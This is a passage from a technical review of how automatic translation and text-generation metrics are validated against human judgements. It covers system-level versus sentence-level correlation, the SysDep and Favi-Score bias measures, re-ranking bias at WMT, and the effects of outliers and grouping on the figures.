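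Filtering depends more than any other use on judging single texts. A company may want to publish good machine translations immediately and send the rest to a human editor. WMT (2026) introduced a shared task for this purpose, in which programs label each translation as error-free or not. The same labels could help developers select training data for language models. Participants may not use reference translations, because a company that already had a human translation would not need a machine translation.

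The correct labels come from human annotation. A translation counts as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors in it. WMT scores the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and TN are the numbers of translations that a program correctly labels error-free and faulty, and FP and FN are the numbers that it wrongly labels error-free and faulty, then:

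MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is Pearson's r with the labels written as 1 and 0, so the task is a sentence-level correlation in another form. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 translations are error-free, and a program produces these labels:

| | Really error-free | Really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled error-free | 120 | 80 |
| Labelled faulty | 80 | 720 |

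The program is right about 84% of the translations, but a program that labelled everything faulty would be right about 80% of them. The MCC is 0.5, which would be a respectable sentence-level correlation for most of the metrics discussed so far. Yet 80 of the 200 translations that the company would publish without checking contain errors, and more data would not make those errors cancel out.

WMT's segments are also several sentences long, so fewer of them are error-free. If 90% of sentences are error-free and errors in different sentences are independent, only 59% of five-sentence segments are error-free.

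A metric could have an excellent sentence-level correlation and still fail at this task. Adding ten points to all its scores would leave every correlation unchanged but push many translations over a fixed threshold. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had this problem when they entered the task with a language model that scores translations without listing their errors. They first chose prompts by how well the scores separated good translations from bad ones across all thresholds. Two versions that did this about equally well could still have quite different MCCs at a particular threshold.

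WMT's annotators were using a new procedure in 2026, so Garland and Berger could not know which threshold would work best. They therefore preferred versions whose MCC stayed fairly high over a wide range of thresholds, even if another version had a higher peak. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) avoided choosing a threshold on a quality scale. Their program looks for errors in three passes, merges the results, and labels a translation error-free if no error is left. The drawback is that one false alarm is enough to reject a perfect translation. Both papers predate the official results, so neither reports how well its labels matched the human ones.

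The human labels limit how well any metric can do. When the Hunyuan team's ten annotators scored the same translation, their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. A translation with an average score of 90 could easily get less than 85 from one annotator.

The requirement that annotators mark no errors may be even less stable. The two annotation teams in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison marked very different numbers of errors in the same outputs. If those errors were scattered at random, 59% of segments would be error-free according to the new team and 3% according to WMT's own team. Real errors cluster in bad translations, which probably makes the gap smaller, and those teams used a different protocol from WMT's 2026 annotators. Still, two teams that agree about the systems could disagree badly about which segments are fit to publish. To handle such disagreement in their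 development data, Garland and Berger averaged the scores where they had two sets of annotations, and counted a segment as unmarked if either set contained no errors.

### Shimorina's comparison of the two levels

Shimorina asked whether the verdict on a metric changes between the system level and the sentence level. Machine translation researchers had often compared the two levels, but researchers in natural language generation (NLG), where programs write text from data, had rarely done so. In NLG shared tasks, researchers usually correlated average metric scores and human ratings across systems. Those with only one or a few systems had to correlate the scores of individual texts.

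Shimorina used outputs from nine systems in the WebNLG Challenge, a 2017 competition in expressing sets of facts in English. Each input was a set of one to five facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, with each fact written as a triple such as "Dublin, capital of, Ireland". Shimorina planned to use 225 inputs, three of each size from each of 15 categories, such as buildings and artists, but used 223 because one category had too few inputs of a certain size.

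Crowd workers rated every text for semantic adequacy (whether it expresses the facts), grammaticality and fluency, on a three-point scale. Shimorina collected three judgements per text and used software to remove unreliable judges. BLEU, METEOR and TER compared each text with three human-written references on average. Shimorina then computed Spearman correlations between the metrics and the ratings, once over the nine systems and once over the individual texts. Three metrics and three kinds of rating make nine pairs:

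| | By system | By text |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR and semantic adequacy | Significant (p < 0.001) | 0.73, significant (p < 0.001) |
| The other eight pairs | Not significant | 0.49 to 0.59, all significant (p < 0.001) |

Shimorina calls this a "strong discrepancy" between the levels and concludes that NLG resembles machine translation. On this view, NLG needs new metrics that correlate better with human judgements of single sentences, because the sentence-level correlations are relatively low. Shimorina also considers the sentence level more relevant because it helps more with error analysis.

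### How much nine systems can show

Most of the discrepancy is in the significance tests, and those depend heavily on the number of data points. Nine systems with 223 texts each make 9 points at one level and 2,007 at the other. Shimorina acknowledges that significance is easier to reach with more points, but the size of the effect is worth working out:

| Data and test | Smallest significant Spearman correlation |
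|---|---|
| 9 systems, one-tailed, 5% level | 0.60 |
| 9 systems, two-tailed, 5% level | 0.70 |
| 9 systems, two-tailed, 5% level shared among nine tests | 0.87 |
| 2,007 independent texts, two-tailed, 0.1% level | 0.07 |

The third row applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false positives. Shimorina seems to have used one, and criticises Reiter and Belz's uncorrected one-tailed tests as less robust. The correction is sound practice, but with it a system-level correlation of 0.85 could have counted as "not significant", while a text-level correlation of 0.08 would easily have been significant.

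Nine systems are too few, even with an ordinary two-tailed test. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of that size would find a significant result only about a third of the time. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87. A study would need about 29 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The eight non-significant results could therefore come from metrics that rank these systems badly or rather well.

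METEOR's correlation with semantic adequacy is significant by system at p < 0.001, which with nine systems requires a correlation of at least about 0.9. The correlation by text is 0.73, so this pair correlates more strongly by system, as in machine translation and as the noise account predicts. The other eight pairs are significant by text but not by system, which does not show that their correlations are lower by system. A pair with a correlation of 0.8 by system and 0.5 by text would fit the usual pattern and still appear in the table as significant only by text.

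The count of 2,007 is misleading as well. Shimorina appears to have pooled the texts of all nine systems, and these texts are not independent. A weak system tends to produce many bad texts, and a difficult input can cause trouble for several systems. If systems account for a share s of the variance in both the metric and human scores, and inputs for a share t, the number of independent texts that would give the same precision is roughly:

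2,007 / (1 + 222s² + 8t²)

In the formula, 222 is the number of other texts from the same system as a given text, and 8 is the number of other texts with the same input. If s and t are both a quarter, the formula gives about 130. This assumes that the nine systems are a sample of systems in general, which matters to someone who wants to use the metric on a new system.

The sentence-level correlations would probably still be significant. Even the lowest of the nine, 0.49, is significant at the 0.1% level with only about 42 independent texts. These metrics do agree with people to some degree about WebNLG texts. But the correlations are much less precise than a sample of 2,007 suggests, so small differences between them may mean nothing.

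Pooling also affects how to interpret the correlations, since part of METEOR's 0.73 comes from telling good systems from bad ones. If systems account for a share s of the variance in both scores, the pooled Pearson correlation is:

pooled = s × (correlation between systems) + (1 − s) × (correlation within systems)

If we apply this roughly to Spearman's coefficient, with s again a quarter and a correlation of 0.9 between systems, METEOR's correlation within systems would be 0.67. That would still be much higher than the 0.33 to 0.40 that Banerjee and Lavie reported within systems for METEOR on translations. If systems accounted for half the variance, the correlation within systems would be 0.56.

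Shimorina calls the sentence-level correlations relatively low, but 0.73 is high for METEOR, especially with so few ratings per text. The WebNLG task may be easier to score. There are fewer ways to express three facts about a building than to translate a newspaper article, and most texts had several references to match. An output that omits a fact also lacks the words for it, which lowers METEOR's recall.

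The practical case for sentence-level scores still holds. The study shows that the choice of level can change the result of a significance test on a metric, but it leaves open how much the correlations themselves differ. Individual texts have a statistical advantage for comparing metrics, because even the equivalent of 130 independent texts is a far larger sample than nine systems.

### Why NLG studies seemed to contradict each other

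Shimorina also discusses a large 2018 survey of NLG by Gatt and Krahmer, which compared studies that had validated metrics against human ratings and concluded that their results were inconsistent. The survey did not mention that some studies had measured correlation at the system level and others at the sentence level.

Mixing the two levels can make a consistent metric look erratic. In the variance model above, a research group that tested the metric with c = 4 on one system's sentences would get a correlation of 0.17, while a group that compared many systems on 1,000 sentences each would get 0.98. A reader who ignored the level would conclude that the metric works in one study and fails in another. If the studies compared only a handful of systems, chance would make the results vary even more.

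According to Shimorina, system-level correlations in traditional NLG evaluations ranged from low to strong, depending on the metric, while sentence-level correlations were usually low to moderate. Shimorina's examples of sentence-level studies are a 2005 study of paraphrasing by Stent and colleagues and a 2014 study of image captions by Elliott and Keller. The studies also used different texts, raters and metrics, so the level is probably not the only reason the correlations differed.

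The best-known NLG study of this kind is by Novikova and colleagues (2017). According to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), it found that metrics based on word overlap agreed poorly with human ratings. The metrics had particular trouble separating medium-quality outputs from good ones, but were better at identifying poor ones. Wei found nearly the opposite for BLEU in Chinese–English translation, where only the good outputs stood out. Metrics like those in the 2017 study could help a developer find the worst outputs, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which ones to publish.

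Oliva and colleagues cite the 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues as confirmation that metrics perform better by system than by sentence. Shimorina is more cautious, saying that Novikova and colleagues noticed that the results depended on the level, but had few systems and reported only sentence-level correlations. If Shimorina is right, the study is good evidence that the metrics did badly on single texts, but much weaker evidence that they did well on systems.

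The review by Oliva and colleagues also shows how little agreement there has been about the right level. They list the level at which the developers of each metric first tested it against human judgement:

| Level of the first test | Metrics |
|---|---|
| System only | BLEU, ROUGE, Sentence Mover's Similarity, AlpacaEval LC |
| System and segment | METEOR, BERTScore |
| System, dataset and segment | BARTScore |
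| Dataset and segment | GPTScore |
| Segment only | Prometheus |

Almost all of these tests produced good correlations, but Oliva and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable. AlpacaEval LC and Prometheus both use language models as judges, but AlpacaEval LC was first tested on its ranking of systems and Prometheus on its scores for single answers. Dataset-level results are a newer complication. Researchers used to compare many systems on one task, but now they often compare a few language models on many datasets and report a result for each.

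Oliva and colleagues conclude that correlations with human judgement are inconsistent, and so inconclusive, and that no metric suits every purpose. They treat the level as one cause among several, along with the dataset, the quality of the systems, the expertise of the raters and the aspect of quality they rate. They do not regroup the older studies by level, so some of the inconsistency they describe could come from mixing levels, as in the 2018 survey.

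Stent and colleagues concluded that metrics measured adequacy better than fluency, while Reiter and Belz found that most metrics agreed more with ratings of fluency than with ratings of accuracy. Stent and colleagues correlated scores for sentences and Reiter and Belz correlated scores for systems, but the kind of text is at least as likely to explain the contradiction. In Shimorina's data, METEOR correlated most strongly with semantic adequacy at both levels. Stent and colleagues studied paraphrases, and a paraphrase that changes the meaning usually changes some words too. Reiter and Belz studied weather forecasts, which can be wrong because of a single number.

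## The view that metrics favour some systems over others

A metric can score single sentences well and still rank systems badly if its scores for one system's translations are consistently slightly too high. Averaging over a longer test set does not remove this error.

### A small error on sentences, a large one on systems

The variance model from the averaging argument can include such an error. The metric's score for a sentence becomes q + b + m, where b is the system bias, a fixed amount by which the metric over-rates or under-rates that system. Suppose that b has a variance of 1 across systems, the same as the true quality q, and is unrelated to it. Suppose also that this metric is much better at telling a system's good sentences from its bad ones, so that c is 16 instead of 4. The metric's scores then have a total variance of 26, while the human scores still have 25, and the pooled correlation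 is:

(1 + 16) / √(25 × 26) = 0.67

The system-level correlation over n sentences is:

(1 + 16/n) / √[(1 + 24/n)(2 + 24/n)]

| Sentences per system | Unbiased metric, c = 4 | Biased metric, c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The biased metric is far better at the sentence level, and it also ranks systems better until the test set reaches about 40 sentences per system. Beyond that, the unbiased metric ranks them better. With 1,000 sentences and normally distributed scores, the unbiased metric orders 94% of system pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the biased metric. The biased metric's system-level correlation cannot exceed 0.71, however large the test set.

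The winner differs between the two levels because the bias is small compared with the differences between sentences but not compared with the differences between systems. Within one system, the metric's scores have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so a one-point bias rarely changes which of two sentences scores higher. True quality varies less across systems, with a standard deviation of only one point, so the same bias often changes which system scores higher. The within-system correlation is 16/24, or 0.67, with or without the bias, because adding a constant to all of a system's scores does not change their order.

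The bias lowers the system-level correlation more when the systems are close in quality. If the variance of q is 0.1 instead of 1, the biased metric's system-level correlation cannot exceed 0.30, but its pooled correlation barely changes (0.65), so a sentence-level test would not reveal the problem.

### Expected Deviation and SysDep

Real metrics may have biases of this kind. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, compare a metric to a measuring stick, which should not change length depending on what it measures. They looked for this bias in XCOMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, using Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems at WMT 2023. XCOMET correlated best with human judgements in that year's metrics task, and its sentence-level correlation for this language pair was 0.65.

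Von Däniken and colleagues use curves that show the average human score of the sentences that received each metric score m. The global curve, f_G(m), covers the sentences of all systems, while system k's own curve, f_k(m), covers only that system's sentences. They estimated both with isotonic regression, which finds the closest-fitting curve that never falls as m rises. They argue that people who rank systems by their average metric scores assume that all these curves are the same.

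The XCOMET curves were far apart. Sentences with an XCOMET score of 0.7 had an average MQM score of −5.2 if they came from Lan-BridgeMT, the best system according to the annotators, and −10.2 if they came from NLLB-Greedy, the worst. (A perfect MQM score is 0.)

To turn this into a number for each system, the researchers convert its metric scores to the human scale with the global curve, average them, and subtract the system's actual human average. They call the result the Expected Deviation:

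ED(k) = average of f_G(m) over system k's sentences − human average of system k

A positive Expected Deviation means that the metric over-rates the system. SysDep, the measure for the metric as a whole, is the largest Expected Deviation minus the smallest. It is meant to quantify the kind of bias that Wei and Jia found in 2021 when they split metric error into bias and variance.

| System | Human average (rank) | XCOMET average (rank) | Expected Deviation |
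|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 (1) | 0.889 (2) | −0.82 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 (2) | 0.893 (1) | −0.49 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.79 (6) | 0.856 (8) | −0.03 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 (12) | 0.820 (15) | 0.53 |
| ANVITA | −6.08 (13) | 0.830 (13) | 1.48 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | −6.36 (14) | 0.825 (14) | 1.63 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 (15) | 0.831 (12) | 2.00 |

XCOMET's SysDep is 2.82, on a scale where the best and worst systems are only 4.47 points apart. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th. Von Däniken and colleagues conclude that this dependence on the system is why a metric can correlate well with human judgements at the sentence level but still rank systems wrongly.

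### Why a fair metric can look unfair

In the table, XCOMET seems to under-rate the best systems and over-rate the worst. Across all 15 systems, the Expected Deviation has a correlation of −0.93 with the human average. Von Däniken and colleagues do not consider that a metric with no system bias would produce the same pattern through regression to the mean.

Take an unbiased but noisy metric. For system k, the metric and human scores both average q, they have the same spread, and their correlation within the system is r. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected human score of a sentence with metric score m is:

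q + r(m − q) = (1 − r)q + rm

The formula still includes the system's own average, so each system has a different curve. With c = 4, r is 4/24, and the curve of a system that is one point better lies 0.83 points higher at every metric score. The curves differ because a weak system's high score on a sentence is probably partly due to luck, so people will on average like that sentence less than an equally scored one from a strong system.

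The curves would coincide only if the metric exaggerated the differences between systems by a factor of 1/r, which is six in this example, so identical curves are a poor definition of fairness.

The variance model also gives the Expected Deviations. For the unbiased metric with c = 4, the global curve has a slope of 0.20, so a system one point below average appears over-rated by 0.80 points, and a system one point above average appears under-rated by the same amount. The standard deviation of these apparent errors is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the biased metric with c = 16. SysDep would therefore tend to be slightly worse for the unbiased metric, even though it orders 94% of pairs correctly and the biased metric orders only 75%.

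The paper's appendices are consistent with this objection. A metric whose scores were unrelated to quality would have a flat global curve, and its SysDep would equal the whole range of the human averages, 4.47. On the same data, BLEU's SysDep is 4.23 and that of chrF, a metric that counts matching runs of characters, is 4.29. A dummy metric that gives each system a fixed score based on its name, plus random noise, gets 4.53. BLEU is noisy, but its SysDep doesn't show that it treats systems almost as arbitrarily as the dummy metric does.

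Von Däniken and colleagues checked whether chance could explain their results. They randomly split one system's sentences in half ten times and calculated SysDep as if the 20 halves were 20 systems. For XCOMET on Chinese–English, the highest value they got from any system was 0.68, far below 2.82, which makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation. But the check does not answer the objection, because two random halves of one system's output have nearly the same average quality, so regression to the mean would barely affect the result.

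Regression could produce more than half of the 2.82, though this is a rough estimate. If XCOMET were unbiased and its scores varied in the same proportions as the human ones, a correlation of 0.65 would make each system's Expected Deviation about −0.35 times its distance from the average. SysDep would then be 0.35 × 4.47, or about 1.6.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the changes of rank, because it pulls all systems towards the average in proportion to their distance from it, and so cannot make one overtake another. People scored ONLINE-M 1.14 points above NLLB-Greedy, yet XCOMET put NLLB-Greedy three places higher. GEMBA-MQM, a language model prompted to mark errors, ranked the two in the same order as people did, so the human scores are probably not at fault. The English–German results are clearer. The worst system there, AIRC, had a human average of −14.2, so regression alone should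 have made it look the most over-rated. But its Expected Deviation was 0.57, while the two NLLB systems, with human averages of −9.5 and −10.8, had 1.14 and 1.79, so XCOMET does seem to over-rate them.

A simpler calculation is to fit a straight line from the systems' XCOMET averages to their human averages and measure how far each system is from the line. This avoids most of the problem because sentence noise largely cancels out in the averages. On Chinese–English, NLLB-Greedy is still the most over-rated system, but by 1.0 points instead of 2.0. ONLINE-M, which had an Expected Deviation of 0.53 in its favour, is under-rated by 0.7. ONLINE-A is under-rated by 0.5, which explains how it could lose two places with an Expected Deviation of almost zero.

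XCOMET is also a less dramatic example than the curves suggest. Its system averages have a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages, and it put 95 of the 105 pairs of systems in the same order as the annotators. Its system biases changed the order near the bottom of the table, but here it still agreed with human judgements better on systems than on sentences.

### Favi-Score

An earlier measure, from *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024), uses preferences instead of scores. Each source text gets one label from a person and one from a metric: system A's output is better, system B's is better, or the two are equal. The usual statistic is the share of texts on which the two labels match. But a metric that is wrong 10% of the time, always in A's favour, can put A ahead when people slightly prefer B. The measure therefore counts how many errors favour each system.

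An error that reverses a preference counts 2, and an error that turns a preference into a tie, or a tie into a preference, counts 1. The sign is positive if the error helps A and negative if it helps B. The Favi-Score is the average over all errors, so it runs from −2 to 2. If A's margin is the number of texts on which A wins minus the number on which B wins, the same score is:

Favi-Score = (A's margin according to the metric − A's margin according to people) / number of errors

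In one of their examples, people prefer A on 600 texts and B on 300, with 100 ties. The metric prefers A on 470 and B on 220, with 310 ties, and makes 480 errors. A's margin over B is 250 texts under the metric and 300 under the human judgements, so the Favi-Score is −50/480, or about −0.10, which means the metric slightly favours B.

If the score is exactly zero, the two margins are equal, and the metric must rank the systems correctly however many individual comparisons it gets wrong. This is the noise argument with its condition stated exactly. A correct ranking does not imply a score of zero, since a metric can favour a system that would have won anyway.

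Random errors, however, do not generally give a Favi-Score of zero. Suppose people prefer A on 60 of 100 texts and B on 40, and a metric reverses 30% of these preferences at random. A loses 18 wins and B loses 12, so A leads by 54 to 46 instead of 60 to 40. The Favi-Score is (8 − 20)/30 = −0.4, even though the metric is not biased towards B and A still wins. The score is negative because A, the better system, has more wins to lose. SysDep has the same problem with weak systems.

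Ties also complicate the comparison, because people often rate two translations as equal, while metrics with fine-grained scores almost never give tied scores. For one pair of English–German systems at WMT 2022, people preferred Online-W on 24.1% of texts and JDExploreAcademy on 18.6%. COMET-22, a trained metric, scored Online-W higher on 57.5% and JDExploreAcademy higher on 42.2%. Von Däniken and colleagues present the increase in the margin, from 5.5 to 15.3 points, as an unfair exaggeration. Without the ties, however, Online-W won 56% of the comparisons according to people and 58% according to COMET-22.

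The researchers applied the measure to metrics for chatbots, summaries and translations, and found some favouritism, by this definition, in every metric. Pairs of systems that a metric ordered wrongly tended to have larger Favi-Scores, though the relationship was weak (a Spearman correlation of −0.25 between the size of the score and correct ordering). On the WMT 2022 data, ChatGPT agreed with people on more single comparisons than any other metric tested (35%), but it was among the less accurate at ordering systems (85% of pairs) and had the highest average Favi-Score (0.23), which fits the researchers' argument. BLEU fits it less well, because it ordered the fewest pairs correctly (70%) but had a slightly lower Favi-Score (0.21).

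The Favi-Score is more informative when it has the same sign for one system against all its rivals. COMET-22 had a negative Favi-Score for a human translation in every comparison, and ranked it well down the list although people had put it joint top. It strongly favoured a system called QUARTZ_TuneReranking. The name suggests that the system was tuned by reranking candidate translations, which may explain the preference.

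### Systems that choose their outputs with a metric

Choosing among candidate translations with a metric is called re-ranking, or quality-estimation (QE) re-ranking if the metric needs no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends this to metrics that need a reference. It treats each candidate in turn as the reference, scores all the candidates against it, and outputs the candidate with the best average score. With 128 candidates, that takes about 16,000 comparisons per sentence.

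Both methods create a system bias. In the earlier example of choosing among ten candidates, the metric's score rose by 1.08 standard deviations more than true quality. Each sentence the system produces gets this excess on average, and other systems get it only if they use the same method.

The obvious remedy is to evaluate with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether it works. They had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro translate into and out of several languages, and compared re-ranked outputs with greedy decoding, which simply takes the most probable next word-piece at each step. These are some of the average scores over 14 language pairs:

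| How the system chose its output | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| QE re-ranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |

MetricX and XCOMET are both trained neural metrics. A system's score on each rises most when the system uses that metric to choose its translations, but it also rises when the system uses the other. Someone who tuned a system with MetricX and evaluated it with XCOMET would therefore report clear progress, even though the system's chrF score would fall.

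Annotators then marked errors in the translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. Re-ranking with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX from Chinese into English, even though other neural metrics had rated those outputs significantly better. In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't been shipped yet. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a fluent translation meaning that the item wasn't in stock, and both metrics scored that translation above the correct greedy one.

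Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR outputs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, which newer language models already have, so only the bias remains. They could afford just one annotator per translation, so the comparison for any single language pair is uncertain. Combining metrics worked better. Annotators significantly preferred the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics to the greedy decoding output, probably because the metrics' errors differed enough to partly cancel out.

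This bias has already affected rankings at WMT. In 2024 Tower-v2, a translation model that used the metric COMET for MBR decoding, came first in the automatic rankings for all 11 language pairs, but the human evaluation did not confirm this result. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined how the bias arises in single translations by comparing a smaller Tower model's MBR and greedy outputs from English into Chinese. COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had got better or worse in about 63% of cases, and most of the distortion came from the third of segments where COMET rose and chrF fell. Even translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average.

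Pombal and colleagues then measured how well each metric compared Tower-v2 with the other WMT 2024 systems. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric separates systems as confidently as people do. COMET, the metric that Tower-v2 had used, scored 0.828. The related metrics XCOMET and MetricX looked like safer choices but didn't remove the bias, scoring 0.820 and 0.822. The unrelated but weaker chrF scored much lower, at 0.596.

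Their correction, MintAdjust, learns from unaffected systems to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. Overall accuracy stayed at 0.828, and accuracy for comparisons with the best systems rose from 0.678 to 0.685. The best of 18 variants reached 0.866 overall, though choosing it after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is.

The organisers of WMT 2025 had warned that their preliminary ranking might have the same bias. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) averaged three trained metrics and two language-model judges to try to dilute it. They included the judges partly to counter re-ranking, but some participants had trained their systems to score well with the same judging method.

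The human results supported this warning. Shy-hunyuan-MT won the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators placed it considerably below the top systems. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 14 language pairs. For English into Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking had put Gemini eighth. All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above Gemini (0.388 against 0.267 on XCOMET), while both language-model judges preferred Gemini (84.5 against 75.0 from GPT-4.1). One would expect this pattern if Shy-hunyuan-MT had been tuned to trained metrics, but the scores alone cannot prove it, and language-model judges also have biases, such as a preference for related models.

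A biased automatic ranking also influenced which systems people evaluated. WMT could afford human annotation for about 18 systems per language pair. It used the automatic scores to choose them, reserving eight places for smaller, openly licensed systems. The systems left out kept their automatic rank as their official result.

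## The view that the figures depend on how the correlation is computed

How good a metric looks also depends on which systems people evaluate, how much those systems vary in quality, how researchers group the scores, and which statistic they choose. Some of the disagreement between the two levels may therefore come from the calculation rather than the metric.

### One bad system can produce a high correlation

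Suppose people score four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 2, 4, 1 and 3. Pearson's r is 0, and the metric puts three of the six pairs in the right order, which is no better than guessing. If we add a fifth system that both the people and the metric score at −20, Pearson's r rises to 0.99, although the metric is still useless for ranking the first four. The fifth system is so far from the others that it accounts for nearly all the variation in both sets of scores.

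Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do, is much less sensitive to the outlier. The fifth system adds four easy pairs to the original six, and the metric orders all four correctly, so accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

An outlier system affects the system-level correlation far more than the sentence-level one. Suppose the noisy but unbiased metric from the variance model (c = 4) scores 15 similar systems, whose true quality has a variance of only 0.1. With 1,000 sentences per system, the system-level correlation is 0.84 and the pooled sentence-level correlation is 0.17. Adding a sixteenth system, four points below the average of the others, raises the system-level correlation to 0.98 but the pooled one only to 0.20. Pairwise accuracy would rise from about 82% to 84%.

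The outlier can also hide system bias. The sixteenth system raises the limit on the biased metric's system-level correlation from 0.30 to 0.71.

In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that outlying machine translation systems disproportionately influenced metrics' correlations, and recommended removing those systems. They also found that metrics did worse at ranking only the best systems. According to Shayegh and Kazemi in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), Kocmi and colleagues introduced pairwise accuracy in 2021 because of this sensitivity to outliers.

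Some of the high system-level correlations from earlier years, such as BLEU's original 0.99, were probably due in large part to outliers. The BLEU comparison included two human translators alongside the machine systems.

### Close systems are harder to rank

Even without outliers, the systems in a metric's test usually differ more than the systems its users want to compare. Deutsch, Dror and Roth studied this problem in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), using two collections of news summaries, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems). In both, people had judged each system's summaries of only 100 of the 11,490 articles in the full test set.

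Researchers normally computed a metric's system scores only on the 100 articles that people had judged, even though developers run metrics on the whole test set. For the same metric and systems, rankings based on two random samples of 100 articles had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.8. With the full test set, the ranking was almost constant. Deutsch, Dror and Roth therefore recommended scoring every article with the metric, including those that nobody had judged. This made the confidence intervals for the system-level correlations 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. Previously, the 95% interval on SummEval for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, had run from −0.09 to 0.84.

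The variance model gives a similar result. With c = 4 and 100 texts per system, the system-level correlation is 0.84. If the metric scores 11,490 texts and people still score 100, the correlation rises to 0.90. Nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from noise in the human averages, which more metric scores can't reduce.

The other change concerned the pairs of systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that the average reported improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. They then computed Kendall's τ only for pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were at most 0.5 points apart:

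| ROUGE-1 and human judgements (Kendall) | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of systems | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs at most 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

These results are a good reason to distrust a gain of half a point, but they aren't evidence of a defect specific to ROUGE. Any imperfect metric does badly on pairs to which it gives nearly equal scores. On SummEval, the pairs within 0.5 points were the closest fifth of all pairs. If score differences are normally distributed, a metric with a τ of 0.45 over all pairs should have a τ of about 0.09 on its closest fifth, which is almost exactly what ROUGE-1 had. BERTScore, which compares words by the similarity of their representations in a language model, had a τ of 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 on the closest fifth, higher than the roughly 0.26 that the same calculation predicts.

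The samples are also very small. A fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs is 24, so a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 pairs correctly and 11 wrongly. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 72%, even if the pairs are treated as independent. Deutsch, Dror and Roth warn that there may be too few pairs for a definite conclusion, and too few human judgements to separate similar systems.

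Sentence-level correlations also depend on translation quality. Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, used a statistical method from finance that estimates how closely two variables are related at each point of their range. They found that metrics did worse, on average, on bad translations than on good ones. Many researchers had instead blamed poor sentence-level correlations on good translations that use different words from the reference. A bad translation shares few words with the reference, which gives the metric little information, and it often contains several kinds of error whose combined effect is hard to judge. People were also less consistent when judging bad translations.

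This agrees with Wei's finding that BLEU separated only the best third of Chinese–English translations from the rest. So a sentence-level correlation also depends on the mix of good and bad translations in the test. Fomicheva and Specia found that metrics were more reliable on neural systems than on the older statistical ones, because the two kinds of system make different errors. Sentence-level figures from different periods are therefore hard to compare, even for the same metric.

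A metric that does better on good translations may still judge them poorly. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal and Farinhas (2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which people had marked no errors, and found that the metrics often overrated or underrated quality.

The correlation can depend on the kind of text as much as on its quality. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, cite a comparison in which two kinds of summarisation metric had Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgements on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

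### Grouping can reward a metric that never receives the translation

Sentence-level results also depend on whether the correlation is pooled, within-source or within-system. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, showed how much this choice matters by building "sentinel metrics", which ought to fail because each receives only part of the information needed to judge a translation. They trained three neural networks to predict WMT's human ratings, one from the source text alone, one from the reference alone and one from the translation alone.

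They then ranked the sentinels alongside the metrics entered at WMT 2023, using Pearson correlations on the Chinese–English data. Metrics that did not differ significantly share a rank, so there are fewer ranks than metrics:

| Metric | Pooled | Within system | Within source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
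| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 (last) |
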